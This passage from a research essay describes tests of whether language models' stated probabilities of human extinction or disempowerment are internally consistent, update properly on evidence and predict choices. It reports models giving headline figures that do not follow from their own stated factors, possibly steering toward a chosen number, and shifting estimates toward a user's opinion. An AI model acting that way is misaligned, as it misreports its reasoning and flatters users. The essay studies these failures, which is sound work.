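| Extinct by 2050 | 3.4% | 8% |
| Extinct by 2100 | 10% | 10% |
| Extinct 2051–2100, given survival to 2050 | 6.9% | 2.2% |
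| Yearly risk up to 2050 | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| Yearly risk after 2050 | 0.14% | 0.04% |

Both sets of answers are coherent, but they imply different theories of the risk. Constant risk fits a hazard such as asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one decade as in another. Risk concentrated in one period fits a dangerous transition, perhaps the arrival of a powerful technology, after which the survivors are fairly safe. Asking only about 2100 doesn't distinguish the two theories.

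A researcher can test a model by asking for the third row of the table in a fresh conversation. If the second model's answer is 7 percent instead of 2.2, its answers imply $0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.07$, or 14.4 percent, by 2100. One answer may be based on a dangerous transition and another on a steady risk.

If a model's forecasts assume a constant yearly risk, its answer to a question with no end date should be very high, since a yearly risk of 0.14 percent would add up to about 76 percent over a thousand years. Kauk asked models for the probability of extinction or disempowerment through AI, with no end date, and got a median of 10 percent. If the same models also answered 10 percent for "by 2100", the two answers together would imply no risk after 2100. That could be a real view, since humanity might be safe once it has survived the arrival of advanced AI, but the models could also be repeating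 a memorised number whatever the date.

Group figures make it hard to judge whether dated and undated probabilities are consistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers' median answer was 5 percent both for the undated question and for the next 100 years. The means were 16.2 and 14.4 percent, which would put almost nine-tenths of the risk in the next 100 years. But different people answered the two questions, and a rough calculation suggests that the gap between the means could be due to chance. A single model can answer both questions, so its answers can be checked against each other.

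The same survey suggests another test. In its questions about when machines will master various tasks, it gave some people dates and asked for probabilities, and gave others probabilities and asked for the number of years. A model can answer both kinds of question. If it puts extinction by 2050 at 8 percent, it should name 2050 when asked by what year the probability of extinction will reach 8 percent.

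Asking a model about only two or three dates may not be enough to check its forecasts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how often 30 models preferred a long-term option at different time horizons. Claude models chose it at most 3 percent of the time for every horizon under ten years and 99 percent of the time at ten years, which looks like a simple cut-off rule. The paper measured preferences rather than probabilities, but a model could apply a similar rule to forecasts, for example by giving a low probability for any date before 2050 and a higher one afterwards. Asking about every decade would reveal the jump.

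### How well models handle nested questions

The evidence on real models is about much nearer events. GPT-4 sometimes gave inconsistent answers when Fluri and his co-authors asked about totals and records that can only move one way over time. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search, on questions from prediction markets and public datasets that resolved within months. For each question, another model wrote chains of events in which each event implies the next, such as winning an election by at least 5 percent and winning by at least 1 percent.

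Along these chains, the system's probabilities moved the wrong way by an average of 1.9 percentage points per step, counting correct steps as zero. On partitions, its totals missed 100 percent by about 47 points, measured as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. "By 2050" and "by 2100" also form a chain, but the study doesn't report chains of dates separately. An average error of 1.9 points would matter far more for extinction than for most elections, because it is over half of the 3.4 percent in the constant-risk example.

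Correcting such errors can create new ones. If a model gives extinction a probability of 6 percent by 2050 and 4 percent by 2100, the nearest consistent pair is 5 and 5. That pair implies that extinction is impossible between 2050 and 2100, which neither original answer suggested. Yuan and colleagues point out that such an adjustment improves the forecasts in some cases and makes a correct one worse in others, because you can't tell from the numbers alone which one is wrong.

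They therefore trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts in a group of linked questions, using the reasoning behind each. Violations fell by 82 to 90 percent and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 percent, about as much as from moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set. The separate answers apparently rested on different considerations worth combining. A similar system could combine the reasons behind forecasts of end states, but its developers would have no outcomes to train it on.

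Asking a model to do the period-by-period calculation itself seems less useful. Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts, one of which told models to estimate the probability for each interval before the target date and compound them. That prompt did not make forecasts significantly more accurate.

Small errors in yearly risk can also build up over time. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) compared survival curves from language models with the actual survival of two groups of cancer patients. The curves fitted best over roughly the first three years in one group and five in the other, then increasingly underestimated survival. A yearly risk that is slightly too high would produce this pattern. If a model put the yearly risk of extinction at 0.20 percent instead of 0.14, the probability of extinction by 2050 would rise from 3.4 to 4.7 percent, and by 2100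 from 10 to 14 percent. The error could easily go the other way for extinction, but the cancer results are a reason not to judge a model's long-run figures by its short-run ones.

### If such machines arrive, and if they don't

Conditions offer a way to check a single probability against several others. Let $X$ be extinction by 2100 and $Z$ the arrival, before then, of machines that outperform people at every task. The law of total probability says that

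$$P(X) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z) + P(\text{not } Z)\,P(X \mid \text{not } Z)$$

Suppose a model gives such machines a 70 percent chance of arriving, and puts extinction at 12 percent if they do and 1 percent if they don't. Its probability of extinction should be

$$0.7 \times 0.12 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.087$$

The researcher then asks for the probability of extinction directly in a new session, because in the same conversation the model could calculate 8.7 percent from its earlier answers.

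If the direct answer is 15 percent, at least one of the answers must be wrong, because a weighted average of 12 and 1 can't be higher than 12. If it is 10 percent, the answers still conflict, but they would agree if the model gave the machines an 82 percent chance of arriving instead of 70. If the answers were as noisy as those in Kauk's data, the 1.3-point gap between the direct answer and the weighted average would be inconclusive even after averaging 25 runs of each question.

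A model can also pass by ignoring the condition. If it answers 10 percent with the machines, without them, and when the question doesn't mention them, the equation holds whatever probability it gives for their arrival. A useful test therefore needs conditions that should change the answer, and the researcher should report the gap between the two conditional answers as well as whether the equation holds.

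*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes p(doom), typically the probability of human extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. Transformative AI here means machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. People often quote a figure without saying which probability it is, so a model that repeats such figures might give 10 percent for both. The two are equal only if transformative AI is certain to arrive or if extinction is just as likely without it. If the model also gives transformative AI a 70 percent chance of arriving, its answers are consistent only if extinction is just as likely without it, which few people who worry about AI would accept.

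Growiec and Prettner also distinguish extinction right after an AI takeover from extinction at some later time. Asking a model how long extinction would take allows a fairly strict check of its dates for AI and extinction against each other. Suppose its answers attribute nearly all extinction risk to AI capable of a takeover, with a 50 percent chance that such AI arrives by 2050 and a 12 percent chance of extinction if it arrives. If extinction would follow at once, the model's probability of extinction by 2050 should be about 6 percent. If extinction would usually take decades, that probability should be much lower.

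### Seven models and the law of total probability

The most careful recent test of this law used invented situations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short sets of records and asked each question in a separate call. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the records show how often each has been right. A source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which. The correct probability that one of the sources is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives

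$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, 0.37 in log-odds, which is like answering 14 percent when the other answers imply 10. Models did almost perfectly when the item stated every number and needed only one simple calculation. They did worst on chains of claims that described the evidence in words such as "usually", where the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku. Questions about end states are more like these chains than like the simple calculations.

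Potash also repeated some items in three wordings to separate noise from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's gap remained. The lasting errors differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Rewordings that led a model to reason longer did not make it more consistent.

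Within every model, answers with large gaps had typical errors two to five times those of consistent answers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because at least one of two conflicting answers has to be wrong. A large gap is still a useful warning for questions about 2100.

These results probably overstate somewhat how consistent the models would be about end states. The prompts contained all the relevant evidence, and Potash kept only items whose main probabilities lay between 10 and 90 percent, a range that excludes many estimates of extinction. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the same check in 45 to 47 percent of cases when the forecasting questions were real. The newer models might do much better on such questions, but results from invented records can't show that they would.

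Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) provides a suitable set of questions about the long-run future. The main question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Four others are about nearer events, which the Forecasting Research Institute chose because they were the most informative about the main question in its study with AI experts and skilled forecasters. Forecasters can also estimate the main probability assuming that each nearer event happens, and again assuming that it doesn't. A model would have to answer 13 questions in separate sessions: the main one, the four indicators and eight conditional versions. For each indicator, the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not, should match the model's direct answer to the main question. No one appears to have published results from this test on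 language models.

Such questions need to make clear what "if" means. The law of total probability uses the chance of extinction given that governments pause AI development, which is different from the chance if someone made them pause. Governments may be most likely to pause after a frightening accident, so a world with a pause could be more dangerous than average even if the pause itself reduces the risk. Potash tested this distinction with tables of battery data, and the models nearly always got it right. Two of them got the same item wrong by giving the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge in a certain way, instead of the rate if all batteries were charged that way.

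### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Many estimates of AI risk break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)$$

Here $S_1$ might be the arrival of very capable AI, $S_2$ its pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones, and $S_3$ a failure to contain it. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the product covers only this one path. A well-known example is Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Carlsmith estimated more than 10 percent, and reviewers who used the same steps got various other probabilities.

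A sceptic can object that such calculations only justify a number the forecaster already had in mind. A forecaster can easily do this without noticing, because small changes to the factors change the product a lot. Factors of 0.65, 0.4 and 0.3 give 7.8 percent. Raising each by 0.1 gives 15 percent and lowering each by 0.1 gives 3.3 percent, and hardly anyone could say why 0.4 is a better estimate than 0.5. The reviewers' different results don't prove that they worked backwards from a conclusion, since they may have disagreed about how likely each step was. But the results do show that forecasters can agree on which steps to multiply and still reach very different estimates.

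The informal poll by Opper shows what can happen when models do such calculations. Its prompt also told them not to change the result afterwards. Grok 4 used the three factors above and got 0.078, then reported 12 percent. Its reply does contain a step between the two, "a small term for black-swan deployment scenarios", but gives no value for it. The term would have to be 4.2 percentage points, more than half of the original product. Three other replies also have a gap between the calculation and the headline:

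| Model | What its own figures give | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large Thinking | 10.6% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 10.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 pro | about 24% | 1% |

Trinity's response described its change as an allowance for uncertainty and 7 percent as a central value, although its range was 5 to 15 percent. DeepSeek calculated 0.375 for its last factor but then used 0.5 "for simplicity". GPT-5.5 pro gave a formula and all its inputs, but its result was off by a factor of 27 before the final conversion to a probability. This could be an ordinary slip or a sign that the model was steering its answer toward a small number.

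These are single replies from an informal poll, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. In several other replies, including those from o4-mini and GLM 5, the reported probability is exactly the product of the factors. This is weak evidence in their favour, because a model can start from 18 percent and produce three factors that multiply to it.

In the poll, Hermes 4 405B gave advanced AI a probability of 0.65 by 2040, Grok 4 gave about 0.65 by 2050, and MiMo V2.5 Pro gave 0.65 by 2100. The models may disagree about dates, which wouldn't make any of them inconsistent, or they may be giving 0.65 because it seems a plausible number for this step, whatever the year. Asking each model about all three dates in separate conversations would show whether its probability rises with later dates. The replies also used different periods for the final risk, from 30 years to a century,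 so the poll's median of 21 percent isn't an estimate for any particular date.

A researcher could test whether a model adjusted its factors to match its headline figure by asking for each factor in a separate session, without mentioning the calculation. If the factors multiply to the headline figure only when the model writes them together, the model probably adjusted them. The researcher could also ask the model to suppose that one factor is half as large. If the headline figure is simply the product of the factors, it should halve too.

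Even a forecast properly calculated from the probabilities of its parts may be no more accurate than a direct answer. On Potash's items, the calculated forecast was more accurate than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model. Breaking a forecast into steps is therefore more useful for finding out what a model assumes than for improving its estimate.

### Predicting answers the model hasn't given yet

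All of these checks look for contradictions, but a worldview's assumptions should also make it possible to predict further answers. A researcher could test this by fitting a few assumptions to some of the model's answers and using them to predict others that were held out of the fitting.

Take the model that gave the machines a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2100, with extinction at 12 percent if they arrive and 1 percent if they don't. The researcher might try to explain its view of extinction with three assumptions:

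1. The machines are equally likely to arrive in any year, given that they haven't arrived yet.
2. If they arrive, there is a 12 percent chance that extinction follows soon afterwards.
3. Without them, a small constant yearly risk adds up to 1 percent by 2100.

The first assumption and the 70 percent figure imply a 32 percent chance that the machines arrive by 2050, and the rest follows in the same way. The table compares the predictions with a baseline that uses 5 percent for every question, which is the AI researchers' median estimate for disaster within 100 years.

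| Held-out question | Predicted from the assumptions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct by 2030 | 0.8% | 5% |
| Extinct by 2050 | 4.1% | 5% |
| Extinct 2051–2100, given survival to 2050 | 4.8% | 5% |
| Extinct by 2100, given that the machines arrived in 2040 | 12% | 5% |
| Extinct by 2100, given that humans are alive and have no such machines at the end of 2075 | 4.2% | 5% |

If the model's actual answers are closer to the middle column, the assumptions explain something that repeating a published figure doesn't. Only the first and fourth questions are much use for testing this, because the two columns nearly agree on the others. A good test would consist mostly of questions on which the predictions differ, and would compare odds, so that 0.8 and 5 percent count as far apart. It would also include a baseline that repeats the model's own figure for 2100, in case the model is repeating a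 number other than the published one.

The researcher must choose the number of assumptions before looking at the held-out answers, because anyone who keeps adding assumptions can fit any set of numbers. There should also be many more answers than assumptions. In the example, three assumptions fit three answers perfectly, so the fit isn't evidence. The held-out answers also shouldn't follow from the fitted ones by arithmetic alone, because predicting 90 percent for survival from 10 percent for extinction would only repeat the negation check.

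Nobody appears to have published such a test on end states, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether a small set of assumptions can predict any current model's answers about the long-run future.

A pass would be evidence of a worldview, though possibly a very simple one, since a model could pass by applying the same textbook formula for constant risk every time. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong assumptions. For example, if a model's answers implied that the machines will arrive in the 2030s or not at all, they wouldn't fit a constant yearly chance of arrival, even if they were coherent. Testing several rival sets of assumptions, all written down in advance, would reduce this problem. If none of them beat the baselines, the simplest explanation would be that the model's answers don't come from a common theory.

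## Whether new evidence moves the answer as it should

If a model's forecasts come from assumptions about how the future unfolds, news that bears on those assumptions should change the forecasts. A researcher can calculate how large the change should be by applying Bayes' rule to probabilities the model itself gives, and so can check an update without knowing how the century will turn out.

### An accident in 2032

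Suppose a model puts permanent human disempowerment by 2100 at 10 percent. A researcher asks how likely it is that, by the end of 2032, a company will lose control of one of its AI systems for several weeks. The model answers 60 percent if the century ends in disempowerment and 20 percent if it doesn't. If the accident ($E$) then happens, the probability of disempowerment ($B$) should become

$$P(B \mid E) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.10}{0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.06}{0.24} = 0.25$$

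Statisticians call this Bayesian updating, and they call the 60 and 20 percent figures likelihoods. Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects how much an accident should change the odds of disempowerment. An accident with likelihoods of 6 and 2 percent would also triple the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9. If the likelihoods are 60 and 20 percent and 2032 ends without such an accident, the probability of disempowerment should fall to $0.04/0.76$, or about 5.3 percent.

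The simplest test takes two sessions. In one, the researcher asks for the probability of disempowerment supposing the accident happens. In the other, the researcher states that the accident has happened and asks for the probability of disempowerment. The two answers should agree if the prompts are otherwise the same. If the report gives the date as January 2033, the supposition has to include that date too, because several years without a catastrophe are also evidence. The model may also assign some probability to the report being false, in which case its answer should move less.

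Since a model could pass by ignoring the accident, the researcher also asks for the two likelihoods in separate sessions and calculates the 25 percent from them. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' updated probabilities with calculated ones in this way, using questions about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would find it acceptable. The typical gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. Even the smallest of these gaps is larger than the whole move from 10 to 25 percent. However, these are small or older models, and moral and cultural questions may produce less consistent likelihoods than questions about accidents.

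Bayes' rule also implies that the average of a model's possible future answers, weighted by their probabilities, should equal its current answer. In the example, there is a 24 percent chance of moving up to 25 percent and a 76 percent chance of moving down to 5.3 percent, so the weighted average is still 10 percent. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property as a test that needs no known outcomes. If an observer can predict from a model's starting answers which way it will revise them, the model is not updating properly. The paper focuses mainly on entrenchment, in which revisions favour whatever the model already leaned toward, and it treats written reasoning as an update from the model's first view to its last. In Kauk's survey, more reasoning hardly changed the average estimate of existential risk, but that average could hide entrenchment if models that started high went higher and models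 that started low went lower.

The order of the news should not matter either, so a model should give the same probabilities whether it is told about an accident before a treaty or after it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant that recommends options to users passed such a test when researchers shuffled the evidence. Those models were trained on the same kind of task, so the result shows that models can learn this property, but not that an ordinary chatbot has it.

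### How far models move

In the studies so far, the most common failure is that models change their probabilities too little in response to new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested base models, which have not been trained as assistants, by reading their token probabilities. In one example, the text is about literature and the model completes "My favourite author is" with Shakespeare or Austen. The researchers measured how much the remark "I prefer reading social observers" changed the odds between the two names, and compared that change with how many times higher the probability the model gave the remark was after one name than after the other.

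The measured and calculated changes went in the same direction in 64 to 76 percent of cases, but the measured changes were only about 30 to 48 percent as large in log-odds. If a model shrank the accident's effect to 40 percent, its probability would rise from 10 percent to about 15 percent instead of 25 percent. Imran and colleagues could not explain the shortfall, but they suspect it is related to their pieces of evidence being much less probable, as text, than the names.

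Imran and colleagues found that larger models did better, up to the largest they tested, which had 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Fluri and colleagues had found no such improvement from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. Imran's score was the correlation between measured and calculated changes, which can be high even if every change is less than half as large as it should be, whereas Fluri's score counted the size of each error.

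Real forecasts are harder to judge because nobody knows the right likelihoods. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used human forecasters as the standard. They took 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, and asked small open models for a probability with and without the news. They then compared the difference with the change in the human forecasters' combined estimate over the same period. They conclude that models often get the direction right but change their probabilities too little. Yet in their results, the models' stated probabilities matched the direction of the human change (up, down or unchanged) in only 22 to 35 percent of cases.

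Part of this failure may come from the measurement. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not register a move from 52 to 54 percent, while any change in the human estimate counted, however small. The human forecasters had also seen everything else that came out in the meantime, while the model saw one headline. When the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model agreed with the human forecasters 49 percent of the time. Showing it the whole series of news items lowered this to 44 percent. A coarse scale would be even worse for end states, since a fall in the risk of extinction from 4 percent to 1 percent would not register.

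Models can also change their forecasts when they shouldn't. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested a forecaster built on a small open model twice on the same questions and found that its answers differed by 6 percentage points on average. Adding five balanced articles about the topic raised the average forecast of the study's three forecasters by 3 to 7 points. Random variation would mostly cancel out in such an average, so the mere presence of the articles seems to have raised the forecasts. A researcher who shows a model an article about an AI accident and sees its risk estimate rise from 10 to 15 percent can't tell whether the accident caused the rise without comparing it with repeat runs and balanced articles. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news made some forecasts more accurate and others less accurate. The reasons for the worse forecasts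 included rumours and too much attention to the latest events.

### One head in two tosses and twenty in forty

Even a perfect Bayesian's answer doesn't reveal how far it will move next. Imagine two observers who know nothing about a coin in advance. One has seen one head in two tosses and the other has seen twenty in forty. If all possible biases of the coin seem equally likely at the start, someone who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should expect heads on the next toss with probability

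$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Both observers therefore say 50 percent. If the next toss is heads, the first should move to 60 percent and the second only to 51 percent. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the content of a belief, and defines the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

To measure weight, they gave a model evidence with some share of heads $\pi$, added $m$ new tosses with a share of heads $\kappa$, and asked for its prediction. After repeating this for several values of both shares, they fitted the formula

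$$\text{prediction} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $a$ is how strongly the prediction still depends on the old evidence, and $S$ is how strongly it depends on the new. The weight is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, $a$ is $64/82$ and $S$ is $16/82$. This gives $w = 16 \times 4 = 64$, the number of old tosses. A model that depends less on the old tosses, or more on the new ones, gets a lower weight.

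The researchers tested nine open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented the same 64 tosses either as a full record, one result after another, or as a summary stating the number of heads and tails. They also asked for the prediction in two ways, as the number of heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. The correct weight is 64 every time. The table shows five of the models, with the number of parameters in billions at the end of each name:

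| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across the nine models, the 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. This makes it risky to assume that the improvement Imran and colleagues found continues in larger models. It doesn't contradict their finding, since they measured something else and most of their models were smaller than any of these.

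When three of the models reasoned in writing before they answered, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. If they miscounted, they usually based their answer on the wrong count. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, its written count and the true count led to different predictions, and in 179 of those it gave the prediction that followed from its written count. Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight each time from the text in their context.

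Some commercial models did well even without much reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, although its reasoning can't be switched off completely. GPT-6 Sol gave the record 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. So on coin tosses, the problem may be small in some of the most widely used models.

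### What this means for a 10 percent risk

A model's stated extinction risk is closer to another case in the same study, because it isn't based on a count of how often civilisations like ours go extinct. In that case, the prompt gives no earlier tosses and only reports that a source with a known record of accuracy puts the probability of heads at some figure. How much weight the report deserves depends on how much one trusts the source. Under the question about 100 tosses, one of the six models tested locally did not revise the reported figure at all, and the others gave it the weight of anywhere from 11 to 288 tosses. The three commercial models gave it the weight of about 1 or 2. Models still disagreed when they reasoned, because they chose different methods. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the new tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source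 was to be right.

Something similar can happen with end states. Take two models that both put disempowerment at 10 percent. One is sure that the danger is at this level. The other thinks there is an even chance that the world is fairly safe, with a risk of 2 percent, or dangerous, with a risk of 18. Now suppose an accident occurs that is three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. The second model should consider a dangerous world 75 percent likely, and its probability of disempowerment should rise to

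$$0.75 \times 0.18 + 0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.14$$

The first model's estimate should stay at 10 percent because it doesn't depend on any question the accident would settle. Both models' responses to the accident are correct. A reader who knows only the 10 percent can't predict either response, so a study that reports only models' risk estimates leaves out how those estimates should change with new evidence, which a forecaster would also want to know.

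The same evidence about coins can have several times the weight in one format as in another, and this may also be true of evidence about long-run risks. A researcher should therefore check whether a full incident report and a one-line summary of it move a model's risk estimate equally far. Researchers should also test chatbots that store summaries of earlier conversations. A chatbot may respond to later news very differently when it has a saved note that the risk is "about 10 percent" than when it has the discussion that produced the note. The coin results do not show that a model's 10 percent is wrong or meaningless, or how far it should move. Coin tosses have an exact answer, but nobody agrees on how an AI accident relates to disempowerment, and extinction can't be repeated like a coin toss.

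### "Vibes based"

A 2024 conversation shows how a model's numbers can change without new evidence. A user asked Claude Opus how likely a future superintelligence was to harm humanity if priorities stayed as they were. It answered 30 to 40 percent, and gave the same range when the user regenerated the reply. The user then asked it to calculate a precise number within that range. Claude multiplied an 80 percent chance that superintelligence arrives, a 60 percent chance of harm without sufficient precautions, and a 70 percent chance that precautions fall short, and got 33.6 percent.

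The user asked whether Claude really expected superintelligence not to arrive "1 in 5 times", or whether the numbers were "somewhat vibes based". Claude agreed that they were somewhat vibes based and raised the chance of arrival from 80 to 95 percent. The odds went from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, which would normally require evidence nearly five times as likely if superintelligence arrives as if it doesn't, but the user had offered no evidence. Claude also lowered the chance of insufficient precautions from 70 to 60 percent, reasoning that people would take the problem more seriously as superintelligence approached. The new overall probability was 34.2 percent, but it would have been 39.9 percent if Claude had changed only the chance of arrival.

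Claude may have given in to the user and then adjusted another factor to protect its headline figure. Or the question may have led it to correct a careless estimate, as a good question might lead a person to do, and that would not be a fault. One conversation can't separate these explanations, since nobody asked the same model a neutral question, such as how it had arrived at 80 percent, or suggested that 80 was too high. The model is also now more than two years old.

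Atwell and colleagues came closer to isolating the pressure to please the user by giving models the same opinion from two sources. In one version a named third party believed that the outcome would occur, and in the other the user did. Either opinion can be evidence, because the person who holds it may know something. But if a model changes its probability more when the opinion is the user's, the extra change probably has more to do with pleasing the user than with evidence, a habit researchers call sycophancy.

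Every model they tested moved further for the user. The table applies their average shifts, which they measured in log-odds on their three everyday subjects, to an imaginary starting answer of 10 percent:

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 14.2% |
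| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.8% | 11.5% |

Telling the smallest model that the user expects the outcome moves its answer slightly more than the accident should have in the first example. GPT-4o mini's answers shifted in response to opinions in general, and it made little difference whose opinions they were. The study can't show whether this shift was too large, because that depends on how much the third party could be expected to know.

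The user's opinion also often pushed a model closer to the calculated figure when the model had moved too little on the evidence. A model that goes only to 15 percent after the accident might reach 25 percent because the user sounds worried, and a researcher who looked only at the final number would mistake this for a correct update. Researchers therefore have to give the model news and opinions separately as well as together.

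Training can reduce the effect. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent updates, and the total shift after a user's opinion fell by a third. But the trained model also shifted a great deal after third parties' opinions, which it had hardly done before. Its responses to users and third parties became more alike, but it was not less easily swayed by opinions in general.

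### News, irrelevant news and disagreement

A test for long-run questions could combine these methods. In separate sessions, the researcher first asks the model for its probability of disempowerment and for how likely each of perhaps a dozen news items would be with and without disempowerment, then writes down the update that each item should cause. Some items should lower the estimate. For example, if the model gives a working treaty on dangerous AI a 10 percent chance in futures that end in disempowerment and a 30 percent chance in the others, news of the treaty should cut its estimate of disempowerment from 10 percent to 3.6 percent.

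Each run then starts with the plain question, and the second message contains a relevant item, an equally long item about something unconnected (such as a new railway line), a balanced article about AI, or disagreement without reasons. The disagreement should come in both directions ("that's far too low" and "that's far too high"), and from a third party as well as from the user. Another group of runs gets only a request to answer again, which shows how much the estimate changes by itself. The unconnected items are needed because irrelevant remarks made stock forecasts less coherent.

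The three hypotheses about where a model's numbers come from predict different results. The entries assume a starting answer of 10 percent and the likelihoods from the accident example.

| Hypothesis | News of the accident | Railway news | "That's far too low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a stable theory | About 25% | About 10% | About 10% |
| It repeats published estimates | 10%, or another familiar figure | About 10% | 10%, or another familiar figure |
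| The prompt produces the number | A change unrelated to the likelihoods | Often a change | A move toward the user |

The first column is not decisive, because a model without any theory could have learned that bad news about AI goes with higher probabilities, and might land near 25 percent by luck. Luck is unlikely to produce the right answers across a dozen items with different likelihoods, since the sizes of the changes have to match as well as their directions. If a model stays at 10 percent because its theory treats the accident as insignificant, its two likelihoods should be about equal, which makes the calculated update close to zero.

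A model that changes its answer when a user merely disagrees may still have a theory, too. It could have a well-founded estimate and also a trained habit of giving way, much as a junior doctor might abandon a correct diagnosis when a patient objects. If the model responds to news by the right amounts when the user gives no opinion, but shifts toward the user's opinion when there is one, it is reasonable to conclude that it has a theory and doesn't always report what follows from it.

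As with rewordings, running each message about 32 times would reduce the noise to about a point. Ten messages would then take 320 requests per model, which would cost $3 to $4 at the average price Kauk paid, and somewhat more with long articles.

A last message could then retract the second one. If the user says the report of the accident was false, the estimate should return to about 10 percent. If the user withdraws the objection ("ignore that, I have no view on this"), an estimate that rose because of it should also fall back, unless the objection led the model to find a real mistake. In that case the model should be able to name the mistake, and it should make the same revision in a fresh session where the user points out the mistake without objecting to the estimate.

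## Whether stated probabilities predict a model's choices

A model that gives permanent human disempowerment a 10 percent probability should sometimes give different advice from one that gives it 0.1 percent. If the 10 percent affects nothing else the model does, it may be only an answer to the question. The tests so far mostly compare probabilities with other probabilities, and a model could pass many of them by being careful with numbers. Comparing probabilities with choices can show whether the probabilities also affect what the model does.

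A model's choice tests its stated probability only if a different probability would lead to a different choice. For example, a model can put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10 percent and still consistently advise a 30-year-old to save for a pension. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of extinction within 35 years is about 5 percent. That lowers the expected value of the pension by about 5 percent, which is too little to make saving a bad idea.

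### A 30 percent risk of heart disease

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions that a stated probability should meet to explain a model's choices. The first, sufficiency, is that the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the choices reveal. The second, monotonicity, is that the choices shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises.

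Sufficiency is easiest to see in an invented case. A model reads the records of 100 patients, one at a time, and gives each a 30 percent chance of heart disease. In separate sessions it reads the same records and decides whether to diagnose the disease. Later, 30 of the patients turn out to have it:

| Model's choice | Patients | Patients with the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose heart disease | 40 | 20 | 50% |
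| Diagnose no heart disease | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The stated probability of 30 percent is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who also knows the model's choices can separate a group with a 50 percent risk from a group with a 17 percent risk. Something in the records influenced the choices without affecting the stated probability. Using the choices as well as the stated probability would cut the average squared error of a forecast from 0.21 to 0.183, or 13 percent.

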